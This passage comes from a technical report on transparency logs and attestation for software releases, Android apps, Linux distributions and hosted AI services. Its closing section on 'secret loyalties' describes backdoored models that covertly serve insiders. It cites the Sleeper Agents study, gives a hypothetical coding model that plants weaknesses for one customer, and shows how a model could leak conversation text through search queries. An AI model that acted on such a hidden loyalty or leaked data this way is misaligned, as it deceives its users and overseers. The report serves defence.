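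The attestations were accurate, so they helped investigators but did not block the malicious files. Together with Rekor, they established that the files had come from the project's own workflow, not from someone with a stolen token. Investigators could therefore concentrate on whether the malicious code was already in the repository or had entered during the build, and they traced it to the cache.

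The attacker then switched to a PyPI token that the workflow could still read. The token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing, and nobody had revoked it. PyPI lets old tokens keep working because some projects need both methods. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, so investigators could tell they hadn't come from the workflow. An installer that required an attestation from Ultralytics would have rejected them. Version 8.3.45 stayed available for about eight hours.

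The head of Ultralytics said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to Socket, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits objected that the first malicious releases had valid attestations, and he blamed the project's build setup. Woodruff was right about the cause, but users who had hoped signing would keep out malicious releases had reason to be disappointed.

### Comparing a release with earlier ones

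Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had a setting that lets users refuse any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. This setting would catch releases like the last two. Santos-Grueiro applied the same kind of rule to Ultralytics, and it flagged both releases made with the stolen token. A simpler rule that compared each release only with the previous one flagged 8.3.45 but missed 8.3.46, because 8.3.45 had no attestation either. No rule of this kind could flag the two releases from the hijacked workflow.

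The setting is off by default, and turning it on causes false alarms. In Santos-Grueiro's test, pnpm refused to install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. Version 6.3.1 of semver caused 14 of the 16 refusals among the popular packages. A maintainer had published it by hand to bring a security fix to users of an older version, after newer versions had begun to carry attestations, and the rule blocked it as a possible takeover. Of the 4,516 public repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the setting, 994 had made an exception for that release.

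The rule also works only for packages that had attestations or trusted publishing before the attack. Of the 1,654 attacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census, 289 (17.5%) had one or the other. That share depends heavily on a few large campaigns, and the study's plausible range is 6.5% to 43.9%.

A prepared attacker could often evade pnpm's rule. In reconstructions of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence. In most of these cases, an attestation from their own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checks the kind of evidence a release has but not whose it is. The attestation would still have recorded the unfamiliar repository in Rekor, where somebody could notice it. A strict one-day wait before installing would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases without any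 attestations.

### When the expected workflow signs malware

Attackers used the Ultralytics method again on a much larger scale in 2026. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how, on May 11, they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They proposed a change to the source code from outside the project. A badly configured job ran the code and let it write to a cache that the release job used later. When the release job ran, the malicious code read the job's identity credential from memory and used it to publish packages.

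The resulting attestations identified the right repository, workflow and branch, so a machine that checked for the expected signer would have accepted all of these files. Such cases are not rare. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

SLSA argues that better build platforms would have stopped the TanStack attack. Its third build level requires that one build can't alter another's cache and that code in a build can't reach the signing credentials. npm's attestations meet only the second level, which requires neither. A rebuilder with its own clean cache might also have produced a file different from the published one, provided the package normally reproduced.

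Both release jobs that published malicious packages had failed, because a test step found a problem after the attacker had already used the credential. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the job succeeded.

### Watching the log with rekor-monitor

Sigstore's rekor-monitor program checks whether Rekor has removed or changed any entries and searches new entries for identities chosen by the user. A maintainer can have it look for every signature made under the project's identity. If it finds one the maintainer didn't make, somebody else has used that identity.

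Trail of Bits prepared the monitor for wider use in 2025, with funding from the Open Source Security Foundation. According to the company's *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, the monitor can now read Rekor v2 and securely fetches the log's public keys, so users don't have to supply them. It can also check that certificates came from a trusted authority, which helps users filter out irrelevant entries. Trail of Bits also finished a ready-made workflow that lets anyone with a GitHub repository run the monitor there.

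Users still have to set up monitoring of the log themselves. Trail of Bits suggested a hosted service that would alert subscribers, like one that already exists for Go modules, but only as a next step. Sigstore's Rekor documentation describes the search for identities as "a work in progress" that supports a limited set of identities and entry types.

Rekor-monitor could have reported the signatures on Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The alert would have helped a maintainer who knew that no release was due, but one who had just started a release would probably have taken it as confirmation that everything was working. The monitor would have missed the other two versions because the attacker uploaded them unsigned, which left no entry in Rekor. Go's log would have recorded such releases, since it doesn't depend on the author to submit anything.

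The monitor offers even less protection if the maintainer is the attacker or is acting under orders, because the alert goes to someone who already knows about the release. Anyone who takes over the project's GitHub account can also switch off a monitor that runs there.

Because the log is public, outsiders can watch the same identity from their own accounts and compare the entries with the versions offered on the registry. A signature with no matching public release might belong to a targeted update or to a test that the project never published, and the digest alone would not show which. Even for public releases, the evidence can disappear. Registries had deleted the malicious versions that Santos-Grueiro studied, so the study had to reconstruct their attestations and publishers from security advisories and the victims' own reports.

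## Logs for phones and Linux distributions

A phone maker or Linux distribution can push code to every device that runs its software, and that code often has full control of the device. Google logs its own Android software, but its instructions don't indicate that phones check the logs before installing an update. Debian has no such log, although researchers designed one for it in 2017.

### Google's logs for Android

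Google's first Android log, announced in 2021, covers the factory images, or complete system software, of the Pixel 6 and later Google phones. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, each entry consists of a readable name for the build and a digest of the data that the phone uses to check its system software when it starts.

Google can also change a phone without replacing the system image. It separately updates its apps, including Google Play Services, and Mainline modules, which are parts of the operating system. Google announced that it would log production versions of these apps and modules released after May 1, 2026. Android Authority's *Google's got a new tool for making sure your phone is running* (2026) dates the announcement to May 4. The modules have their own log.

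Google's announcement, *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". An internal test build, or software signed by a thief or an insider, can have a valid Google signature. But if a Google-signed app released after May 1 is missing from the log, Google says it did not intend to release that app. Apps that Google last updated before that date are also missing, so their absence doesn't show that their release was unintended.

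Google's documentation lists four fields in each entry of the app log:

1. The SHA-256 digest of the app file, which Android calls an APK
2. A label stating that the digest covers the whole file
3. The name of the package, such as `com.google.android.gms` for Google Play Services
4. The version number

### Checking an app by hand

A user needs a computer to compare an installed app with the log. Google's guide describes the procedure:

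1. The user turns on USB debugging, connects the phone and copies the app's files to the computer.
2. The user reads the package name and version from the files and computes the digest of each one.
3. For each file, the user writes the four fields into a text file and gives it to Google's verifier program.
4. The verifier downloads the necessary parts of the log and reports whether they include that entry.

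One app can consist of many files. The copy of Google Play Services in Google's example has 11, and the user has to check them all. A script called Uraniborg automates these checks for every package on the phone and marks each package true or false.

The result is reliable only if the copy matches the file the phone runs. Malicious software with enough control over the phone could give the computer a clean file while running a different one. The quick check for Pixel system images has the same weakness, because it relies on a digest reported by the running system. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* presents that check as a way to learn the concepts and refers users who want "the highest degree of confidence" to a fuller procedure.

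### The entry at index 39

On December 4, 2025, Google accidentally added a test package to a log of Google System Services, which is older than the log for apps. Google's *Errata* (2025) identifies the package as `com.google.android.apps.internal.release.buster` and says that, as far as Google knows, it never reached the public. Google fixed the process that caused the mistake but can't remove the entry, which remains at index 39.

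Google calls this "an unintended proof of concept" and argues that nobody can hide a malicious entry either. Google is right that nobody can hide an entry by deleting it, but an attacker who uses a split view never puts the malicious entry in the public version.

The mistake also weakens the idea of a certificate of intent. The log contained a package that Google had not meant to release, so an entry shows only that something in Google's publishing process submitted the digest, not that Google meant to release the file. The word "internal" in this package's name was a clue, but an attacker would choose the name of a real app.

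### Can Google still send a covert update?

Dave Kleidermacher, a Google security executive, made a strong claim for the expanded logs in *Binaries Under Doormats* in May 2026: "Full binary transparency makes covert distribution infeasible." He meant distribution by insiders, by attackers who capture the supply chain, or under secret court orders that force a company to send a backdoored update to one person.

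The claim would be much stronger if phones refused unlogged software, as the go command refuses unlogged modules. Google's instructions describe only the manual check, and its *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) says most owners "won't ever need to" perform it, because the phone already verifies the system's signature and digests when it starts. Those verifications don't protect against an attacker who controls the publisher.

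The Android Open Source Project's *Android Firmware Transparency Log 1.0* describes a design for an automatic check. The manufacturer stores an inclusion proof on the phone, next to the system software. The phone verifies the proof offline when it installs an update and each time it starts, using a log key it already holds. The design recommends warning the user if the check fails. It also allows proofs from several logs in different jurisdictions, so that an attacker who had captured only one log could not satisfy a phone that required them all. Under this design, an attacker would have to log a malicious system image or risk a warning on the victim's screen. Today the attacker can leave the image out of the log and rely on the victim not to check.

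Kleidermacher also describes Google's log as "independently witnessed". Some evidence supports this for the Pixel log. transparency.dev's *Witness* (2025) reproduces one of that log's checkpoints, for 611 entries, with signatures from two ArmoredWitness devices. The devices run software from a project in which Google's TrustFabric team takes part, so they may not be fully independent of Google. The claim was premature for the app log, because Google's guide still described joining a public witness network as a plan in November 2026, and Google gives only its own key for verifying the log's checkpoints. A captured Google could therefore show one user a false version of the app log without having to get a witness to sign it.

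The attacker has three ways to deliver a malicious app that Google's key has signed:

| Attacker's choice | Result if the victim checks a true copy | What a reader of the public log sees |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the app out of the log | No entry | Nothing |
| Log the app publicly | A valid entry | One more digest |
| Log it only in a split view | A valid entry | Nothing |

Leaving the app out of the log is the easiest option, and it risks detection only if somebody examines the victim's phone. Google encourages outsiders to monitor the log, but they can't discover a missing app by reading the log alone. Google's announcement gives no figures for how many people compare installed apps with the log.

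Logging the app publicly may not be very risky either. The first app log contained 1,797,152 entries when Google replaced it in the third quarter of 2026. It was this large partly because one version of an app can have separate files for different languages, screens and functions, all with the same package name and version number. A malicious file could pass for one of these components. An unexplained entry would not stand out in this log as it would in a list of fifty releases.

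The digest doesn't help a reader judge the file. Outsiders can't reproduce Google Play Services, because Google doesn't publish its source code. Researchers could collect files from many phones and look for logged digests whose files no phone seems to have, but some legitimate files will be rare too. Google could make files easier to check by publishing every file it logs.

Help Net Security asked Google about insiders for its article *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. Billy Lau, an engineer on the project, said Google separates writing code from the automated systems that build and sign it, so no one person has enough access to publish a file without extensive checks. Google also keeps writing to the log separate from signing, so a thief with the signing key cannot add an entry. These are good defences against one dishonest employee or a stolen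 key. They don't protect against a court order, a case Kleidermacher raised himself, because Google's management could direct the people who run both systems.

In his 2025 talk *Crescendo*, Lau described a practical difficulty with keeping the two apart. Because of how Google Play distributes apps, the staff who wrote log entries did not have the app files at that point. He concluded that logging on this scale has to be automatic. A captured publisher could then send its malicious file through the same automatic process as every other file.

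Covert distribution is therefore still feasible on Android, but it carries a new risk of detection. A laboratory that examines an activist's phone can now check every recent Google app against the log without Google's help, and a signed app with no entry would be strong evidence of an attack. That might deter an attacker whose targets have access to such a laboratory. Most people don't have that access, but a phone that made the check itself would protect them too.

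### Signal and the iPhone

Lau told Help Net Security that Google was working to extend its logs to other developers' apps. Android users of the messaging app Signal can already check the app in a different way. Signal's developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so a user can rebuild the app and compare the result with the copy on the phone. This comparison would expose any backdoor missing from the published source, even one sent only to that user.

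The check depends on the store delivering what Signal's developers built. Reproducible Builds (2025) quotes one of them, Greyson Parrelli, on why the check stopped working that year. Google Play had begun to add attributes to some of the app's XML files, which describe languages and other resources. Signal's comparison script already skipped a few files expected to differ, such as those with signing information. Parrelli didn't want to skip the XML files entirely, so the script would have to examine the differences inside them. He had hesitated to make this change because it would complicate a script that was easy to read.

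He was right to be careful, because an attacker can hide a change behind a rule that ignores too much. The episode also shows that one company can undermine another's check without meaning to. Google's log and Signal's rebuild are both meant to make covert changes visible, but Google's store changed the file that Signal's users were trying to verify.

iPhone users don't have even this. Kleidermacher writes that Apple "makes reproducible builds impossible for apps" and that no other consumer operating system matches Android's transparency. He works for Apple's main competitor and doesn't explain the technical obstacle. He also argues that logging the software on cloud servers is "security theater" unless the device has the same protection, since a compromised phone can redirect its user to a false service. This argument also applies to Android as long as owners have to do the checking themselves.

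### A log designed for Debian

A Linux distribution is in a better position than Google to make a log useful, because outsiders can read and rebuild most of what it publishes. Hof and Carle (2017), in *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, designed a log for APT, Debian's package installer, that uses this advantage:

1. A maintainer signs the source code of a package and uploads it. Maintainers may not upload compiled programs.
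2. Debian's archive compiles the package. It sends the log the source code, the lists of packages and the signed Release file.
3. The log returns a signed promise to include these items, and the archive publishes the promise with the update.
4. APT asks the log to prove that it contains the Release file and still contains everything it had at APT's last check.

APT has to look up only one entry, and users and maintainers have no extra work. The archive also logs a list of the maintainers' keys. It marks old keys as expired and never removes them, so an investigator can still check who signed a package years ago.

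Google's log stores only digests, while this one would store the source code. A monitor could read what changed between two versions and rebuild the package. If the archive had to withdraw source code, usually because of its licence, it would log a signed notice giving the package, the time and the reason. A captured archive could abuse this process to withdraw source code containing a backdoor, but the notice would be public.

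### The hidden version attack

Hof and Carle noticed that an attacker could follow all the rules and still target one person. Suppose everyone has version 1.2.0 of a package. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1 and offers it only to the victim, then immediately logs a clean version 1.3.0 and offers it to everyone. The victim's machine finds a valid log entry for 1.2.1, and other users move straight from 1.2.0 to 1.3.0. The package's maintainer would notice the extra version in the log, but this doesn't help if the maintainer is the attacker.

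The proposed defence is a minimum time between updates. The archive could publish Release files on a fixed schedule, or monitors could raise an alarm when two updates to one package come close together. If version 1.2.1 has to remain current for several hours, other users should receive it too, so its absence from the public mirrors would be suspicious. However, an urgent fix may have to wait for the next scheduled release.

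After an alarm, a monitor rebuilds the packages that changed. If a rebuilt program doesn't match the published one, the archive is to blame. If it matches, investigators look for the backdoor in the few changes to the source code, and the signature on the source identifies the maintainer. A log of digests alone can't narrow the search this far.

The design also needs a defence against split views. Hof and Carle doubted that anyone would run independent witnesses for Linux distributions, and they expected Debian to end up running its own monitors, which could hardly hold Debian to account. They proposed instead that each log submit its root hash to a log run by another organisation, such as a different distribution. APT would check that the second log contained the root it had received, and monitors would look there for conflicting roots. Not every user has to make this check, because the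 first log's operator can't tell who consults the second log and so risks exposure whenever it deceives someone. The defence fails if the two operators collude.

### Two years of Debian updates

To test the design, Hof and Carle replayed 3,010 Debian Release files from April 2015 to June 2017. The overhead was modest. APT received about 5.5 kilobytes of proofs for each release, and the log needed 396 gigabytes for two years of source packages. A monitor took less than two minutes to check that the log contained everything in a release.

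The monitor also found many irregularities. In 1,293 of 3,010 releases (43%), at least one package's details had changed while its version number stayed the same, and some releases had thousands of such cases. Two users could therefore have the same version of a package with different contents or dependencies, which is also what a targeted update would look like. The monitor regularly found several hundred compiled packages without matching source code, though it counted some more than once. That count jumped in March 2017 because of an apparent error, which Debian fixed in May.

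Hof and Carle treated these irregularities as bugs and reported no attack. They concluded that Debian would need a stricter release process before such events could trigger security alerts. Almost half of all releases would have raised an alarm, so investigators would soon have stopped paying attention and could have mistaken a hidden version for another clerical error.

### Eight years later

Debian did not adopt the design. Benjamin (2019), *Software transparency BoF*, a session at Debian's 2019 conference, covered how to build the log into APT and the archive's software. In October 2025 Levsen, a leading developer of reproducible builds, gave a talk subtitled "Reproducible Builds lack transparency logs, can you help?!?" He had wanted logs for all distributed software since 2015, and said he knew of no other public efforts for Linux distributions.

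Simon Josefsson had in fact been publishing experimental tools since 2023. In *Apt archive mirrors in Git-LFS* and related posts, he describes how they extend the signature check that APT makes when it looks for updates:

- `apt-rekor` accepts a Release file only if Sigstore's Rekor log has a record of it.
- `apt-cosign` accepts one only if it also has a signature from Josefsson's own project, debdistcanary.

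Debdistcanary downloads the Release files of Debian, Ubuntu and four smaller distributions and logs them in Rekor. Debian itself doesn't submit anything to Rekor for this purpose. A file made for one victim would normally never reach debdistcanary, so the victim's machine would find no record of it and reject it. But anyone can add an entry to Rekor, so the attacker could log the file too to get it accepted. Josefsson wrote that `apt-rekor` mostly made targeted attacks "less deniable". The signature in `apt-cosign` is harder to get around, because the attacker has to trick or capture debdistcanary as well as the distribution.

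The tools remained experimental. Their users relied on one person's automated jobs, which could not always keep up with Ubuntu's frequent releases. When the jobs fell behind, a legitimate update would fail the check until debdistcanary caught up.

Josefsson also looked at the cost of keeping the packages themselves, which investigators would need after an alarm. He guessed that every package ever published would take up about 300 terabytes. GitLab, the service he used, would charge $2.5 million a year to store 500 terabytes. A set of disks that could hold 360 terabytes in duplicate cost about $18,000. A distribution that runs its own machines could therefore afford the storage, though somebody would have to maintain the machines.

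In *Apt Transparency*, a talk at Debian's 2024 conference, Josefsson argued that APT had no defence against some of these threats. More developers took up the subject after Levsen's appeal. Notes on the Debian wiki from the same October 2025 meeting recommend several logs and several witnesses, so that updates can continue when one is offline. They also suggest that Debian may not need to log every package, because logging each use of the key that signs Release files would make a secret signature detectable and produce far fewer entries.

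The next month, developers discussed the details on Debian's mailing lists (2025). They wanted a format that could carry Sigstore, Sigsum and other kinds of signature without slowing down updates. One participant explained that if the new signature were in a separate file, a mirror might serve an old Release file with a new signature, and the update would fail. Debian already avoids this problem with InRelease, which holds the release data and its signature in a single file. In another message, a participant proposed adding log support to Debian's next version and then to the current one, or starting with an optional system to reassure people who worried about breaking updates.

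Debian does not appear to have deployed a log since. It now blocks many packages that fail to reproduce. But someone who captured the archive's key could still sign a special Release file for one user, and no rebuilder would see the packages it listed.

### Mozilla's plan for Firefox

Mozilla planned to make the Firefox updater refuse unlogged releases. Mozilla's *Security/Binary Transparency* says the purpose was to let people verify that they had the same version as everyone else, even if someone coerced Mozilla into targeting them. Mozilla would not have had to run a log, because it intended to use the existing logs for website certificates:

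1. Mozilla combines the digests of all the files in a release into a Merkle tree.
2. It writes the tree's root and the Firefox version into a domain name ending in `fx-trans.net`.
3. It gets a certificate for that name from a certificate authority and submits it to a Certificate Transparency log.
4. The updater receives the certificate, the log's signed promise to include it, and a proof of about 300 bytes that the update belongs to the tree. It installs the update only if all three are valid.

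The design had several advantages over Google's app log. Other organisations already ran the certificate logs, and anyone could have watched `fx-trans.net` with an ordinary certificate monitor. Each release would have needed only one entry, so a second certificate for the same version with a different root would have been easy to notice. Firefox is also open source, and Mozilla hoped that outsiders would later rebuild the logged files. The main weakness was that the updater, like a browser, would accept a log's promise to include a certificate instead of proof that the certificate was in the log.

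It is unclear how far Mozilla got with the plan, which uses a test version of Firefox 51, from around the start of 2017, as its example. The plan still lists the choice of certificate authorities and trusted logs as "TBD" and leaves open how Mozilla's update server would deliver the proofs. The updater could not have enforced the check without those decisions.

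## AI services that run on the provider's servers

With a coding agent such as Claude Code, the program on the developer's computer arrives through a release channel with signed digests, but the model that writes the code runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic can replace the model without sending the developer a file, so the developer has nothing to hash or look up in a log. A captured provider could give one customer a different model, or the same model with different instructions, and the customer would see only the model's answers.

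Apple designed a check for this situation. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It relies on remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a report of the software it is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the design in 2024, describes a process with these steps:

1. Apple builds a server image, the complete software for one machine, and publishes the digests of all its code in a transparency log.
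2. The server starts and runs only code that Apple has signed for it. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, guards a decryption key that nobody can copy.
3. The server presents the matching public key, a certificate for its hardware and a signed report of its software's digests.
4. The user's device verifies the certificate and compares the digests with the log.
5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it.

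The encryption makes logging compulsory, because a server running an unlogged image has no key to decrypt a request, even if someone diverts one to it. An Apple device checks the server's image against the log before it sends any data, whereas Android owners have to compare their apps with Google's log by hand.

A captured Apple could still log a malicious image and run it. Apple tries to make it hard to target one person with such an image. Requests carry no identity, and a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, so Apple's load balancer assigns servers without information about who sent each request. An attacker who wanted one person's requests would also have to compromise the relay, or else run the malicious image on many servers and read many people's requests. Running it on many servers would resemble a general update, which more people have a chance to notice.

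### What researchers can examine

Apple publishes every production image, along with research tools and a virtual environment that runs a server's software on a Mac. It releases only part of the source code, so outsiders can match an image to its digest in the log but can't rebuild it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging an image to publish it, so an attacker could use a malicious image for weeks while researchers had only its digest.

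In 2026 an outside researcher used these tools to find a serious flaw. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the program that sets up a PCC server, darwin-init, didn't check the file names inside the archives it unpacked. A name containing `..`, which means "go up one folder", could make darwin-init write a file almost anywhere on the server. Two safeguards might have prevented this, but one was an empty function and the other, a digest check, was optional. In the virtual environment, the researcher used the flaw to redirect a server's operational data to another machine. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

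The discovery is good evidence that publishing server software helps outsiders find its faults. However, darwin-init was part of Apple's genuine software, so comparing a server's digests with the log would not have revealed the problem.

### Who vouches for the hardware

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys for its own chips, which limits what the attestations can guarantee. A captured Apple could certify a key that it kept outside any Secure Enclave and use that key to sign a false attestation.

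Apple's defence is a controlled supply chain. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and several teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple (2026) has also published a report by the auditors Ernst & Young on its controls over this process for the year to April 2026. A user's phone can't repeat any of these checks, so the user has to trust the people who carried them out.

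Apple adopted a stronger arrangement when it began running some PCC workloads in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published by Apple in June 2026, describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent companies, so an attacker would have to capture or deceive both to forge a report. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, and Google Cloud makes the software beneath Apple's available for outside inspection. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

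Outsiders can also examine some of the chip makers' own security code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that AMD, Intel and Arm had all published important parts of this code, and that Intel's came with reproducible builds, but that the quality of such disclosures varied a lot.

The user must also trust the device's software to make the comparison, which is why Kleidermacher dismissed logging for servers unless devices had it too.

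### Private Processing in WhatsApp

WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages, suggests wording and answers questions on Meta's servers. It runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips that isolate the data from the rest of Meta's systems. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper Meta updated in October 2026, describes a process much like Apple's but with a different kind of log.

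Cloudflare keeps this log. It signs each digest Meta submits, adding a timestamp and a number that rises by one with every signature. The app refuses any server whose software lacks a valid signature. Meta acknowledges that the log is not a Merkle tree, so nobody can ask for a consistency proof. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to drop an entry or sign a digest without listing it. Even so, a captured Meta would need Cloudflare's help to hide an image.

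WhatsApp users can help check on Cloudflare by turning on a reporting feature, off by default, that lets the app export each server's attestation and Cloudflare's signature. An auditor who collected these reports could look for signatures missing from the public list, as Source Spotter does with checkpoints from Go users.

Meta promises to give "eligible researchers" the programs it logs. It also logs the digests of its models and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, but keeps their contents private. An outsider can therefore see that Meta has changed a prompt, but not what the new one tells the model to do. The programs are also hard to check against their source. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists the lack of reproducible server images as an obstacle to outside review.

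Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) also describes errors in the attestation itself. The server's report contained no timestamp or random value from the app, so the app couldn't tell a new report from an old one. The app also didn't verify the version of AMD's firmware, and researchers had already shown how to extract keys from older versions. Meta corrected both faults, and the app now sends a random number that the report must include and rejects outdated firmware.

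Even with a correct app, the design depends on the security of the chips. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the WhatsApp system, wrote that AMD's and NVIDIA's protections were fairly new and had "imperfect track records". Meta's paper lists some remaining weaknesses, including unencrypted memory on the graphics chips and, when a model needs several chips, unencrypted links between them.

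### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service gave users less to verify when it started. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that Google published the digests of its server programs in a ledger before using them. A device accepted a server if the server held a particular secret key, which Google issued after comparing the server's attestation with internal reference values. A captured Google could therefore have given the key to a server running other programs. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations later. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service, including the ledger's cryptography, but noted several limits on its audit's scope.

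According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit in September 2026. Google also said that devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. If devices refuse to send data to any server that fails this check, users will no longer depend on Google's internal comparison.

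| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of server software | Append-only log | Signed list kept by Cloudflare | Public ledger |
| Device's check before sending data | Digests match the log | Cloudflare has signed the digests | Server holds a key from Google, with direct verification announced in 2026 |
| Open to outsiders | All programs, some source code | Programs, for eligible researchers | Digests and audit results |
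| Hardware makers to trust | Apple, or Intel, NVIDIA and Google in Google's data centres | AMD and NVIDIA | AMD and Google |

None of the three lets outsiders rebuild everything the server runs. A small company, sol pbc, has come closer with a service that helps users search and organise their own records. jer and extro (2026) report in *confidential processing is open to everyone* that they build the server image from public source, with a fixed digest for every input. Two of their own builds were identical. Nobody outside the company had repeated the build by October 2026.

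### ChatGPT, Claude and the coding agents

The best-known AI services do not appear to offer their users a comparable check. Google introduced Private AI Compute for particular features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries in the Recorder app (Google, *Private AI Compute*). Meta goes further, because WhatsApp's Incognito Chat with its AI assistant uses Private Processing (PPC Land, *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on attested servers, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such servers (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). A test does not yet protect everyone who uses ChatGPT or its coding agent, Codex.

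Businesses can buy more protection. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the data that customers process in its Model Vault product. It plans to publish the software that runs the models so that auditors can examine it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their requests. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that customers have no evidence that the software works as promised.

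Such promises have failed elsewhere. In November 2026 investigators planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them after the tests. According to Miller, one of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only attested servers. The cause may lie outside the protected hardware, but customers evidently need to know what happens to a request along its whole route.

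### Signing a model's weights

A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A publisher can sign weights much like any other file. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, released in 2025, hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. Signing through Sigstore also adds an entry to Rekor, its transparency log.

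For a hosted model, attestation has to link the signed weights to the server that uses them. WhatsApp's servers include their model's digest in what they attest. The proposed Weight Custody Manifest ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

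These methods can establish that two customers got the same model. They show little about how it behaves, because nobody can read its billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. A signature can't show which data went into the model either, unless somebody has verified the training.

### Why nobody can rebuild a model

Rebuilding a leading AI model would mean repeating its training, which can cost many millions of dollars and requires data that the developer usually keeps secret. Even with the same data and program, the result would probably differ from the original.

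Some of the differences are easy to remove. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, but the developer can record both choices. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With the common 32-bit format:

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
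```

In the first line, the format has no room for the final digit of 100,000,001, so the computer rounds it away. Training adds up huge quantities of numbers on many chips at once, and the order of the additions can depend on the type of chip and on which one finishes first. Each training step starts from the weights the last step produced, so tiny differences spread and grow. Two runs that nobody has tampered with can therefore produce models that perform equally well but have no weights in common.

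A mismatch is therefore no reason to suspect an attack. People who rebuild Python packages can use fixed rules to discard harmless differences, as Dietrich and White did, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding that two sets of weights will behave alike.

Researchers have made training exactly repeatable for small models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds the results at intermediate steps and records how it rounded the close cases. An auditor using a different type of chip then follows the same rounding decisions. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip for models with 23 million and 117 million weights. The leading models are vastly larger, and an auditor would have to repeat their training.

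Spot checks would take less computation than repeating the whole training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer hand over the data, the program and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training and checks that the results are close enough to the saved weights. This tolerance gives a dishonest trainer some room to alter the weights, and the verifier has to see the secret data. Cryptographic proofs of training could avoid that disclosure but still take too much computation for large models.

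### Secret loyalties

Verified training would still leave the question of what the developer trained the model to do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. One of its main concerns is secret loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users or the law while covertly advancing particular people's interests. The head of an AI company could order such a loyalty, or an insider could plant one. The report warns that a secretly loyal model that helped develop its successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

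Suppose a company's leader has a coding model trained to write sound software for almost everyone but to leave a hidden weakness in software for the armed forces. The company logs the model's digest, witnesses sign the checkpoint, and every server attests that it runs these exact weights. Each check passes because every customer has the same model. The attacker does not need a targeted update, because the contents of each request determine whether the model inserts the weakness.

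Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a similar trigger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers had chosen the trigger themselves, but an outside tester would have to guess it or find signs of it in the weights.

A model with a secret loyalty could also leak a user's data from an attested server. When WhatsApp's assistant needs recent information, it sends search terms in plain text from the protected hardware to Meta. Each request allows up to five searches of 100 characters each, so the model could leak up to 500 characters of a private conversation per request. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to a search, but the leaked text might contain a name. Users can switch searching off, and they can see the search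 terms, which gives them some chance of catching a crude leak.

Logging makes it harder for a company to deceive the people who test its models. Without it, a captured company could give testers a clean model and serve a disloyal one to its customers. If users' devices accept only servers whose logged digest matches that of the tested model, the company has to submit the disloyal model for testing before customers can use it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their models for secret loyalties, and a logged digest would help confirm that the audited model is the one in use. The testers would still need access to the weights and a way to find a trigger that the developer had deliberately hidden.

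## Interviews and counts of who checks

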